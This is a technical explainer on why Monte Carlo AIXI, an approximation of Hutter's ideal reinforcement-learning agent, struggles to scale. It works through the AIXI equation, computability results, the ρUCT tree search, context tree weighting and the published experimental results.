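# Why stochastic (Monte Carlo) AIXI is hard to scale to complex environments and long planning horizons

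## What is AIXI, and what does its stochastic version change?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, one that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and collects as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) to define the problem of artificial intelligence. He pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a good driver, because nobody had stated precisely what problem a driver solves. His one-line definition covers driving, chess and every other task, but no computer can compute it.

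Monte Carlo AIXI is a working program based on AIXI. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2010), which Hutter coauthored, presented it as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. The program learned small games and mazes. Its difficulties with anything much larger stem from AIXI's definition.

### The agent and its environment

In each cycle, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. In a maze, the observation might be the walls visible from the agent's square, and the reward might be, say, 10 for finding the exit and −1 for any other step. The history is the full record of past actions and percepts, and it is the only information the agent has. A policy assigns an action to every history. An environment is formally a rule that assigns a probability to each possible percept,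 given the history and the latest action. The only restriction is that an action cannot affect earlier percepts.

Most methods of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assume that the current state of the world is enough to predict what comes next. AIXI doesn't assume this, so a percept may depend on something that happened a million cycles ago. No situation ever repeats, because each one includes the whole history, which only grows. Hutter had large environments in mind from the start, and his reference case is an agent with a video camera that exchanges about 2<sup>16</sup> bits with the world per cycle and lives for 2<sup>32</sup> (roughly 4.3 billion) cycles. There are about 2<sup>65536</sup> possible action-percept pairs, and the agent will meet almost none of them.

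The planning horizon, m, is the number of future cycles whose reward the agent counts when it chooses an action. Hutter's example is chess with a reward only for winning. An agent with m = 1 sees no difference between moves until the last one and plays terribly, while an agent whose horizon is much longer than a game tries to win. A longer horizon is not always better. Suppose an agent gets reward only on holiday, and may take l days of holiday after √l days of work. With 110 days to live, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With an infinite horizon, working a little longer first is always better, so the agent never takes a holiday and its total reward is zero. Hutter considered the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI, and the usual practice is to fix a finite m.

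### The equation, term by term

In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k^*=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_{k+m-1}}\sum_{x_{k+m-1}}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_{k+m-1}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{k+m-1})\,=\,x_1\ldots x_{k+m-1}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a<sub>i</sub> is the action in cycle i, x<sub>i</sub> the percept and r<sub>i</sub> the reward inside that percept. (Veness and colleagues let the indices run one cycle further; stopping at k + m − 1 makes m exactly the number of rewards in the bracket.)

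At the right of the equation, U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and q is a program that acts as the environment, taking in actions and printing percepts. The last sum runs over every program whose output matches both the percepts the agent has received and the future percepts being considered. Each program contributes 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction of the 1960s. It quantifies Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations. AIXI needs no separate learning rule, because any program that a percept contradicts drops out of the sum and the probability is divided among the remaining programs.

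The bracket holds the total reward along one possible future. Everything to its left is the expectimax calculation, which alternates for m cycles between averaging over percepts, because the agent does not control them, and maximizing over actions, because the agent chooses them. Each maximum comes after the percepts of earlier cycles, so the result is a branching plan in which later actions depend on what the agent has seen.

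A longer horizon can lead AIXI to explore, even though its equation has no separate term for exploration. Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1. Both print a reward of 1 whenever the agent goes left. When it goes right, the shorter program always prints 0 and the longer one always prints 4. With a horizon of one cycle, left is worth 1 and right is worth 4/9, so the agent goes left. With a horizon of three, going left throughout is worth 3. Going right once reveals which program is correct. If it is the shorter one, the agent goes left for the two remaining cycles and collects 2; if it is the longer one, the agent keeps going right and collects 12. The weighted average is 28/9, or about 3.11, so the agent now goes right first.

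Veness and colleagues call the expectimax half *planning* and the weighted sum over programs *learning*. The learning half needs little experience. They give a bound of K ln 2 on its total squared prediction error over all cycles, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment. If the environment's rules fit into 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693, however long the agent runs.

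The bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, and good prediction does not guarantee good results. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives reward forever or never. The action that leads to reward in one environment leads to none in the other, so an agent that cannot know which environment it is in will fail in one of them. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but he regarded this as only a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

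These results don't account for computing time. Hutter gives the example of RSA encryption. To read an encrypted message, AIXI would only have to learn a short program that finds the prime factors of the public key and then decrypts the message. The task counts as easy because the program takes few bits, although the program might run for longer than the age of the universe.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

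The last sum cannot be computed exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever print the required percepts. Some programs run forever and print nothing more, and no general procedure can identify all of them.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If such a program existed, a copy of it could be used to build an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. AIXI's actions would match the copy's, so it would receive no reward and its estimate of future reward would fall towards zero. But this environment is computable, so it has a fixed positive weight in AIXI's mixture, and deviating is worth at least that weight. Once the estimate falls below that weight, AIXI should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that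 the program computes its actions. The argument holds for every universal Turing machine.

Programs can still approach many incomputable quantities. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent should meet at least this standard, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. They found that AIXI by default does not meet it, for two reasons. First, when two actions have exactly equal value, the estimates of which is better may keep changing forever. Second, with an infinite horizon, the original formula counts only rewards in futures that never end, but some programs in the mixture may stop producing percepts.

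The proof that AIXI is not limit computable depends on this second difficulty and holds for particular universal machines. When the lifetime is finite and given as an input, Leike and Hutter prove only that AIXI is incomputable. An ε-optimal agent, whose expected reward always stays within a small margin ε of the best achievable, never has to resolve an exact tie. Such an agent is limit computable if its lifetime is finite, or if its horizon is infinite and rewards collected before an environment ends also count. Hutter wrote in 2003 that an algorithm could converge on AIXI's exact action, but the later results support this only for the ε-optimal version. The difference matters little in practice, since he also called the convergence extremely slow and of no direct use.

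### AIXItl and the price of a time limit

The natural repair is to put a cap on the programs. Hutter first considered keeping the whole equation but admitting only environment programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. The agent becomes computable, and the time it needs per cycle is of order

$$(|\mathcal{A}|\cdot|\mathcal{X}|)^m\cdot 2^l\cdot t$$

with |𝒜| the number of actions and |𝒳| the number of percepts. Planning supplies the first factor, which is exponential in the horizon. Learning supplies the second, exponential in the length of the programs. Hutter dismissed this agent as practically useless even if one ignored the factor 2<sup>l</sup>, because in chess it would only outdo players that search every line by brute force, and those are poor players.

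His better proposal, AIXItl, removes the first factor by searching through whole agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. Before the first cycle, AIXItl goes through all possible proofs up to a certain length, keeps the candidates proven never to overestimate their reward, and discards those longer than l bits. In every cycle, it runs each remaining candidate for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but lack a high provable estimate.

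The computation time per cycle is of order t · 2<sup>l</sup>. For l = 100, about as much information as twelve typed characters, 2<sup>l</sup> is roughly 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that could complete 10<sup>18</sup> of these runs every second would need some 40,000 years to choose one action. The search for proofs takes additional time, and Hutter expected it to take far more than the cycles themselves over any reasonable lifetime. He thought a direct implementation was possible, at best, for toy environments.

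### What Monte Carlo AIXI replaces

Veness and colleagues gave up the claim to match every program of a given size and approximated the planning and learning halves of the equation separately. For planning, they replaced the exact expectimax calculation with ρUCT, a tree search that estimates the same value by simulating many random futures, each m cycles long, from the agent's learned model. For learning, they replaced the sum over all programs with FAC-CTW, which averages over a family of simple statistical models that each predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. The weighting still favours simpler models. The search can draw futures from this mixture as if it were a single known environment, because a weighted mixture of environments is itself an environment.

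Each replacement gives something up. Random sampling leaves most futures unexamined when there are many of them, and the estimates are sure to converge on the true values only with enough time. The loss on the learning side shows in the general form of the error bound. For an agent that spreads its beliefs over any model class (the set of candidate environments it considers), the total squared error is at most

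$$-\ln w_\rho + D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$$

for whichever model ρ in the class makes this smallest. Here w<sub>ρ</sub> is the weight that the model starts with, and D measures how far its predictions diverge from those of the true environment μ over the cycles so far. AIXI's class includes every computable environment, so D can be zero and only the starting weight matters. In a small class the best model may be a bad one. D then keeps growing with every cycle, and the guarantee of good prediction is gone.

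The word "stochastic" in "stochastic AIXI" refers to the random sampling in the planner. The original AIXI already covers environments that involve chance, such as dice games, as well as predictable ones like chess. Veness and colleagues note that its equation can be rewritten as a sum over probabilistic environments, each weighted according to its complexity. Some learning methods use policies that choose actions at random, but AIXI's policy assigns one definite action to each history. The planner samples possible futures only to estimate which action is best.

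This report examines the claim that Monte Carlo AIXI is hard to scale for two reasons. The first is that the number of possible futures multiplies with every cycle added to the planning horizon. The second is that the agent's small model class may contain no good description of complex data such as images and sound.

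## How does Monte Carlo AIXI learn and choose an action?

In each cycle, Monte Carlo AIXI searches for the best action, acts, receives a percept and updates its model of the environment. Because the search relies on that model, a good decision needs both a good model and enough searching.

The largest environment in which Veness and colleagues tested the agent was a version of the arcade game Pacman. The agent can move in four directions, which takes 2 bits to encode. Each percept has 24 bits, of which 16 describe nearby walls, ghosts and food and 8 encode the reward. The agent plans m = 4 cycles ahead and runs 500 simulations (imagined futures) per decision. It can use up to the last 96 bits (its context depth, D) to predict the next one.

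### The search for an action

The planner, ρUCT, adapts UCT, an algorithm that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 and that worked well in Go-playing programs. UCT plans over the states of a known environment. ρUCT replaces the state with the agent's whole history, and the known environment with the agent's model, written ρ.

The search builds a tree with two alternating kinds of node. At a decision node, the history ends with a percept and the agent has to choose an action. At a chance node, the history ends with an action and the environment has to respond. These match the alternating maxima and averages of the expectimax calculation. Every node stores the number of times the search has visited it and the average reward collected from there to the horizon. Each simulation has four phases:

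1. **Selection.** The search starts at the present history and moves down the existing tree. It picks an action at each decision node and samples a percept from the model at each chance node.
2. **Expansion.** When the model produces a percept that is new at that point in the tree, the search adds a decision node for it.
3. **Simulation**, or rollout. From the new node, the search picks actions at random and samples percepts until the imagined future is m cycles long.
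4. **Backpropagation.** The search goes back up the path and updates the visit count and average reward of every node on it.

During selection, the search needs to visit promising actions often without ignoring an action that merely had bad luck in its first few trials. At a decision node with history h, it takes the action

$$\arg\max_a\left[\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}\,\right]$$

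where V̂(ha) is the average reward collected after action a, T(h) is the number of visits to the node, and T(ha) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The smallest and largest possible rewards are α and β, and m is the number of cycles left before the horizon, so the division puts the averages on a common scale. Any action that the search has not yet tried comes first. Aslanides and Everitt (2018), in *AIXI Tutorial Part II*, label the two terms "value estimate" and "exploration bonus". The bonus shrinks as the search tries an action and grows slowly while it tries others.

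The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, four cycles remain, and the search has visited a node 100 times. The first visit was a rollout, 90 visits went left with an average total reward of 2.4, and 9 went right with an average of 2.0. The value estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, and the square roots are about 0.23 and 0.72. With C = 1, left scores 0.83 and right scores 1.22, so the search tries right again. With C = 0.1, the scores are 0.62 and 0.57, so it goes left. Raising C therefore makes the search tree shallower and bushier.

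If the search goes right and collects a total of 3, the average for that action rises from 2.0 to (9 × 2.0 + 3)/10 = 2.1. The search also uses an average at decision nodes, where expectimax takes a maximum. This average approaches the maximum because the search picks the best action in a growing share of its visits.

The rollouts need no knowledge of the environment beyond the model, but their early estimates are poor because the simulated agent plays at random after the first move or two. If there are four actions and a reward requires three particular moves in a row, a random rollout finds it on average once in 64 attempts, even with a perfect model. As simulations accumulate, the tree reaches the horizon along the promising paths, and random moves are no longer needed there. In the limit, the rollout policy doesn't affect the result, but it matters a good deal with only a few hundred simulations.

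After every action, a full expectimax tree for Pacman would have a branch for each of the 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million) percepts that 24 bits can encode. ρUCT adds at most one decision node per simulation, so 500 simulations add at most 500. ρUCT works best when a few percepts account for most of the probability, because the search then returns to the same nodes and can build on what it stored there.

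The agent can stop the search at any time and take the action with the highest average at the top of the tree, ignoring the exploration bonus. Once the real percept arrives, it can keep only the part of the tree below the actual action and percept.

### What the consistency result guarantees

Veness and colleagues take over a theorem from Kocsis and Szepesvári, which they apply by treating each history as a separate state. With a suitable C, and for every margin ε > 0,

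$$\lim_{T(h)\to\infty}\Pr\left(\left|V^m(h)-\hat V^m(h)\right|\le\epsilon\right)=1$$

where V<sup>m</sup>(h) is the exact expectimax value and V̂<sup>m</sup>(h) is the estimate from the search. In words, the estimate becomes as accurate as one likes, with a probability that approaches 1, as the number of simulations goes to infinity. The probability of picking an inferior action goes to zero.

The statement does not bound the error after any finite number of simulations, such as 500, and the number needed for a good estimate rises steeply with the horizon. It also concerns the value under the model the search uses, so if that model is wrong, more simulations bring the estimate closer to a wrong value.

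The proof has a gap. The exploration bonus comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. In a search tree, however, an action's payoff depends on the choices the search makes further down, and those choices change as it learns. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the original proof used a lemma that requires a form of independence that the payoffs don't have. The proof required large errors to become exponentially rare, but earlier work had shown that they become rare only at a slower, polynomial rate, even for ordinary slot machines.

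Shah and colleagues repaired the result by changing the bonus. For an action tried s times in t visits, they replaced √(log t / s) with a bonus proportional to t<sup>1/4</sup>/s<sup>1/2</sup>. After 10,000 visits to a node, the numerator is 10, compared with about 3 in the original, so the search returns to rarely tried actions much more often. They proved that with this bonus, the error after n simulations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, except for the part caused by errors in the values at the bottom of the tree.

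Their fix doesn't directly cover ρUCT, which samples every percept at random. As *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) points out, Shah and colleagues rigorously analysed only deterministic environments and discussed the extension to random ones in an appendix. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) uses polynomial bonuses in random environments and describes logarithmic ones as "not sufficient to prove convergence". *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses a bonus of the same form as Shah's and proves convergence with random transitions for a search that penalises risk as well as high average cost.

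The convergence proof for the published ρUCT algorithm, which uses a logarithmic bonus, is incomplete, though closely related algorithms have better proofs. None of these results shows that ρUCT fails to converge. The gap has little practical effect on an agent that stops after 500 simulations, because even a sound proof of the original statement would not bound the agent's error.

### Predicting the next bit with a suffix tree

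The learning half of the agent treats the history as one long string of bits and predicts each new percept bit from the bits just before it. Its basic model is the prediction suffix tree, which uses a long context where that improves the prediction and a short one elsewhere. Veness and colleagues give an example with three leaves:

- If the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3.
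- If the last two bits were both 0, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.5.

The tree checks the second-to-last bit only when the last bit is 0. After the string 1110, the last bit is 0 and the one before it is 1, so the tree assigns probability 0.3 to the next bit being 1.

The agent has to learn both the probabilities at the leaves and the shape of the tree. For the probabilities, it uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimate. If a leaf has so far seen a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is

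$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

At a leaf without data, the estimated probability of a 1 is 1/2. After a single 1, it is 1.5/2 = 0.75. After three zeros and a one, it is 1.5/5 = 0.3, and after thirty zeros and ten ones, it is 10.5/41, or about 0.26, close to the observed frequency of 0.25. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1, so the model can recover from a surprise. After ten zeros in a row, for example, the probability of a 1 is still 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. The formula is the exact Bayesian answer for a coin of unknown bias, under a standard prior that favours no particular bias strongly.

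The agent chooses its own actions, so it doesn't need to predict them and doesn't update any counts with action bits. It still adds these bits to the history, where they serve as context for later bits. The same recent percepts can therefore lead to different predictions after "left" and after "right".

### Averaging over every tree

The agent doesn't know which tree shape suits its environment, so it takes a weighted average over all of them up to depth D. Each tree's starting weight comes from a binary code that lists its nodes from the top, with a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf above the maximum depth. Leaves at the maximum depth need no symbol, because they cannot branch. A tree with a code of Γ bits gets a starting weight of 2<sup>−Γ</sup>. With D = 3, the code for the three-leaf tree is 10100 and its weight is 1/32; with D = 2, the code is 101 and the weight is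 1/8. The weights of all the trees add up to 1. This weighting favors smaller trees, much as AIXI favors shorter programs.

With D = 2, there are only five trees, so the whole calculation fits in a table. Suppose the history is 1001, and the first two bits serve only as context. Each tree must then predict a 0 after the context 10 and a 1 after the context 00. The probability that a tree assigns to these two bits is the product of its KT estimates. This is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 if the tree puts both bits in the same leaf, because the earlier 0 lowers the estimate for a 1, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if it puts them in different leaves.

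| Tree | Code | Starting weight | Probability of the two bits | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no context | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 40% |
| Uses the last bit only | 100 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 10% |
| Uses a second bit only after a 1 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 10% |
| Uses a second bit only after a 0 | 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 20% |
| Always uses two bits | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 20% |

The combined share of the total weight held by the two trees that distinguish 10 from 00 rises from 25% to 40%. The simplest tree falls from 50% to 40% but still has more weight than any other. Larger trees gain weight only when the data support the extra detail.

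This method soon becomes impossible as D grows. A tree is either a single leaf or a branching node with two smaller trees below it, so each extra level squares the number of trees and adds one. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, then 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths 3, 4 and 5. For D = 96, the number of trees has more than 10<sup>28</sup> digits. Going through the trees one by one takes time of order 2<sup>2<sup>D</sup></sup>.

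Context tree weighting (CTW), a data-compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the same average in time proportional to D. It keeps one large tree in which every possible context up to length D has a node, and each node counts the zeros and ones that followed its context. Every smaller tree is a pruned version of this one, so they can all share the same counts. Each node n then has a weighted probability

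$$P_w^n=\begin{cases}P_{kt}^n & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D\\[4pt]\tfrac12P_{kt}^n+\tfrac12P_w^{n0}P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where P<sub>kt</sub><sup>n</sup> is the KT probability of all the bits that followed context n, and n0 and n1 are the two longer contexts below it. The two halves of the second line stand for stopping at this node and for branching further. Multiplying out all the choices between stopping and branching gives one term for each tree, with exactly the weight from its code.

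In the example, the node for "the last bit was 0" has recorded a 0 and a 1, so its KT probability is 1/8. Each of the two contexts below it has recorded one bit, with probability 1/2. The node's weighted probability is therefore 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/16. No bit has followed a 1 yet, so that side of the tree has probability 1. The weighted probability at the top of the tree is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × (3/16 × 1) = 5/32. Multiplying each starting weight in the table by the probability next to it and adding the five products also gives 5/32.

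To predict a bit, the agent divides the probability at the top of the tree after adding that bit by the probability before adding it. In the example, the probability at the top was 1/2 after the 0, and adding a 1 would make it 5/32. The mixture therefore gave a 1 a probability of (5/32)/(1/2) = 5/16, or about 31%. The simplest tree alone would have given 25%, and the trees that distinguish the two contexts would have given 50%.

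The saving is possible because each new bit follows only one context of each length, so only the nodes on a single path from the top of the tree to depth D change. The average over the trees is exact, so the only approximation in learning is the choice of model class.

### One tree for each percept bit

The agent in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) used a single CTW mixture for all the bits of a percept, which can mix up different kinds of information. In Pacman, a bit that reports a wall and a bit that belongs to the reward may follow the same few bits. A shallow tree then adds both to the same counts, even though they are unrelated. With a deeper tree, the surrounding bits may be enough to identify a bit's position in the percept, depending on the encoding.

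The factored version, FAC-CTW, uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, so Pacman needs 24. Tree i predicts bit i from the last D + i − 1 bits, which consist of the D bits of history before the percept, including the latest action, and the i − 1 earlier bits of the percept itself. In Pacman, the tree depths run from 96 to 119. The probability of a whole percept is the product of the 24 predictions. Later bits can depend on earlier ones, so the agent can learn, for example, that a high reward tends to come with a particular observation.

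Working with bits lets a tree use the informative parts of an observation and ignore the rest. If each whole percept were instead treated as one symbol from a large alphabet, two percepts that differed in a single irrelevant bit would be unrelated symbols, and the agent would have to learn about each one from scratch. In tests by Veness and colleagues, the factored version did no worse than the single tree, and slightly better in some environments.

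They also proved that FAC-CTW learns well in environments where the next percept depends only on the latest action and the last n cycles, through a rule that never changes. If D is large enough to cover those cycles, the total squared prediction error grows at most logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle approaches zero. Real environments often depend on events further back or on patterns that suffix trees cannot express compactly, and the theorem doesn't apply to those.

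Veness and colleagues argue that if the agent can also recover from every mistake in such an environment, its long-run average reward should approach the best achievable. They admit that the argument isn't completely rigorous. One step requires a countable set of models, while KT estimates amount to a mixture over a continuous range of probabilities. The argument also relies on ρUCT being consistent, and the proof of that is incomplete.

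### Updating the model inside an imagined future

During a simulation, the search samples each percept from the model one bit at a time. The agent adds the imagined action to the history and uses the first tree to compute the probability that the first percept bit is 1. It draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability, updates the first tree as if the bit were real, and adds the bit to the history. It then repeats these steps for the remaining bits, using the next tree for each, until it has used all 24 trees. After four imagined cycles, the simulation has generated 96 percept bits, and the trees' counts include these imagined bits.

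Like AIXI, the agent can favor exploration over a longer horizon, and it needs these temporary updates to do so. Suppose one lever always pays 55 and the agent has never tried another, which pays either 100 or nothing. If a single KT estimate covers the new lever, the agent initially gives it a 50% chance of paying 100. Pulling the known lever twice gives 110 over two cycles.

If the agent starts with the new lever and the imagined pull pays off, the updated estimate rises to 75%, and a second pull is worth 75. If it pays nothing, the estimate falls to 25%, and the agent goes back to the known lever for 55. The plan is worth 50 + (75 + 55)/2 = 115, so the agent should try the new lever first. Without the temporary update, the estimate would stay at 50%, the agent would always return to the known lever, and the plan would be worth only 105.

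In principle, this gives the ideal balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows, if the model class contains the true environment and computing power is unlimited. But the search counts only benefits that arrive within m cycles, so Veness and colleagues also made the agent take some random actions during learning.

Before the next simulation begins, the agent has to remove the imagined data from its trees so that it starts from the same model again. It does this by going backwards through the imagined bits and reversing each update at the nodes it changed. It can also write the temporary changes to copies of the affected nodes and then discard the copies. Both methods avoid copying every tree in advance, which would be slow, and rebuilding the trees from the history, which would take longer with each cycle.

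When the search ends, the agent performs an action in the real environment and receives a percept. It updates the 24 trees with the 24 new bits, this time permanently, and the next cycle begins.

### What one cycle costs

Veness and colleagues give two formulas for computational requirements, in which |O| is the number of possible observations and |R| the number of possible rewards. Each percept has log₂(|O||R|) bits.

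$$\text{one simulation: } O\big(D\,m\log(|O||R|)\big)\qquad\qquad\text{one real percept: } O\big(D\log(|O||R|)\big)$$

Each percept bit requires updating about D nodes on one path through its tree. For Pacman, a real percept therefore takes about 96 × 24 = 2,304 node updates. A simulation covers four percepts, so it takes about 9,216 updates, and 500 simulations take about 4.6 million. Choosing an action therefore takes 2,000 times as many node updates as learning from its result.

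These figures are rough. Reversing the updates after each simulation approximately doubles the work, and the greater depth of the later trees adds about 12%. The formulas also describe only how the work grows, without constant factors such as the time a particular computer needs for one update.

Neither formula depends on the agent's age, so the millionth cycle takes no longer than the first. Memory use grows because the trees add nodes for new contexts, but by at most about 2,300 nodes per cycle in Pacman. Doubling D or m only doubles the time a simulation takes. The number of simulations the agent needs for a good decision rises much faster with the horizon, but the formulas don't include it.

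## What has Monte Carlo AIXI solved, and with how much computation and experience?

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine environments. It came close to the best possible average reward in eight small ones, using 250 to 25,000 simulations per action. In Pacman, the ninth and largest, it learned to play sensibly but not well.

### The eight small domains

Most of the domains are standard test problems in which the agent sees only part of what matters.

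Three of them are mazes. In the 1d-maze, the agent moves left or right along a row of four squares and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the third. In the 4×4 Grid, it receives 1 for reaching the bottom right corner and then lands at random on one of the other 15 squares. Every observation in these two mazes is the same, so the agent can work out its position only from its past actions and rewards. In the Cheese Maze, the agent observes the walls around its square, but the 11 squares produce only six different observations. It receives 10 for finding the cheese, −10 for bumping into a wall, and −1 for any other move.

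In Tiger, a tiger is behind one door and a pot of gold is behind another. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door with the gold and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's true position 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent begins in a chair. It hears the tiger only while sitting, it must stand up before it can open a door, and the gold is worth 30.

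The other three are games. The agent plays TicTacToe against an opponent that moves at random. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent's only weakness is that it plays rock again after winning with rock. Kuhn Poker is a tiny form of poker with three cards, in which players either pass or bet one chip. The agent plays second, against an opponent whose strategy cannot be exploited, and can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average.

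During learning, the agent explored by acting randomly with probability εγ<sup>t</sup> in cycle t. Veness and colleagues chose ε and γ separately for each domain. In TicTacToe, the probability started at almost 100% and was still about 61% after 500,000 cycles. To evaluate the agent, they switched exploration off at various points, ran it for 5,000 cycles and recorded its average reward per cycle. The scores therefore measure how well the agent could play with what it had learned, and exclude any reward it lost while exploring.

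All the experiments ran on a workstation with two quad-core 2.53 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. In the table, D and m are the settings for the learning phase, when the agent always ran 500 simulations per action. The last three columns give the resources it needed to play near-optimally in the evaluation phase.

| Domain | Action / observation / reward bits | D | m | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
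|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 1 / 1 / 1 | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese Maze | 2 / 4 / 5 | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| 4×4 Grid | 2 / 1 / 1 | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | 2 / 2 / 7 | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 2 / 3 / 8 | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| TicTacToe | 4 / 18 / 3 | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 2 / 2 / 2 | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
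| Kuhn Poker | 1 / 4 / 3 | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Pacman | 2 / 16 / 8 | 96 | 4 | best score unknown | – | – |

The longest horizon was 12 cycles, in a domain with only two bits per percept. The horizons are short because the computation needed to plan well rises quickly with the horizon m.

Several domains have rules simple enough that we can calculate the best possible score. In the 4×4 Grid, an agent that cannot see where it is should alternate between moving right and moving down. This strategy reaches the corner in 62/15 cycles on average, so the best average reward is about 0.242. Monte Carlo AIXI scored 0.24.

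In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, an ordinary round averages zero reward whatever the agent plays. But if the agent plays scissors, it loses to rock a third of the time, and the opponent then plays rock again, which the agent can beat with paper. This gives one certain win in every four rounds on average, or 0.25 per round, which is the agent's score. In TicTacToe, a win earns 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 per move. The agent scored 0.60.

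### Experience and search are separate costs

Kuhn Poker took the most experience and the least search. At 0.1 seconds per cycle, its 5 million cycles last almost six days. Learning is probably slow because luck decides most rounds. The agent wins or loses at least one chip every round, while a perfect strategy gains only about 0.06 of a chip per round on average, so it takes many rounds to tell a good strategy from a slightly worse one.

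Tiger took 200 times less experience but 100 times more simulations. After the agent has listened once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while listening again has a reward of −1, so listening is better by 5.5 points. The search has to detect this difference in very noisy data, because an agent that acts at random often opens the wrong door and loses 100 points. Over a horizon of five cycles, the total reward varies by about 100 points from one random future to the next.

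If 500 such simulations are divided equally among the three actions, chance typically throws off the estimated difference between listening and opening by about 11 points, twice the actual difference. With 25,000 simulations, the typical error falls to about 1.6 points. ρUCT starts with the same noise but does somewhat better, because its growing tree replaces the random moves with good ones.

In most of the other domains, 1,000 simulations were enough for good play. For this comparison, Veness and colleagues used models that had learned from 50,000 cycles, or 500,000 in TicTacToe, and varied only the search effort.

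Monte Carlo AIXI matched or beat two earlier agents that learn from their histories, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every domain where they could be compared. U-Tree divides histories into groups and splits a group when the data suggest that its members lead to different rewards. Active-LZ predicts the future with a method based on Lempel-Ziv data compression.

The comparison has some weaknesses. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own, though they tuned its settings for each domain. Their version spent so much time testing possible splits that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days of training, which is why some of its results are missing. Active-LZ learned much more slowly than the other two. It also had to go through every possible percept in each cycle, which was impractical in TicTacToe, which has 19,683 possible observations. Monte Carlo AIXI could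 handle that domain because its trees work with single bits. However, U-Tree and Active-LZ need much less computation to choose an action, since they look up stored estimates instead of searching.

### A simpler planner does almost as well

Veness and colleagues tested how much the search tree contributes by replacing ρUCT with a one-step rollout planner that used the same learned model, horizon and number of simulations. This planner tries each possible first action many times, picks all later actions at random, and chooses the first action with the highest average reward. Because it builds no tree, it cannot improve the later part of a plan.

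| Domain | Gain from the search tree | Average reward with ρUCT | Average reward with one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 4.94 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cheese Maze | 0.03 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| TicTacToe | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Tiger | 0.01 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Kuhn Poker | none | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4×4 Grid | none | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1d-maze | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |

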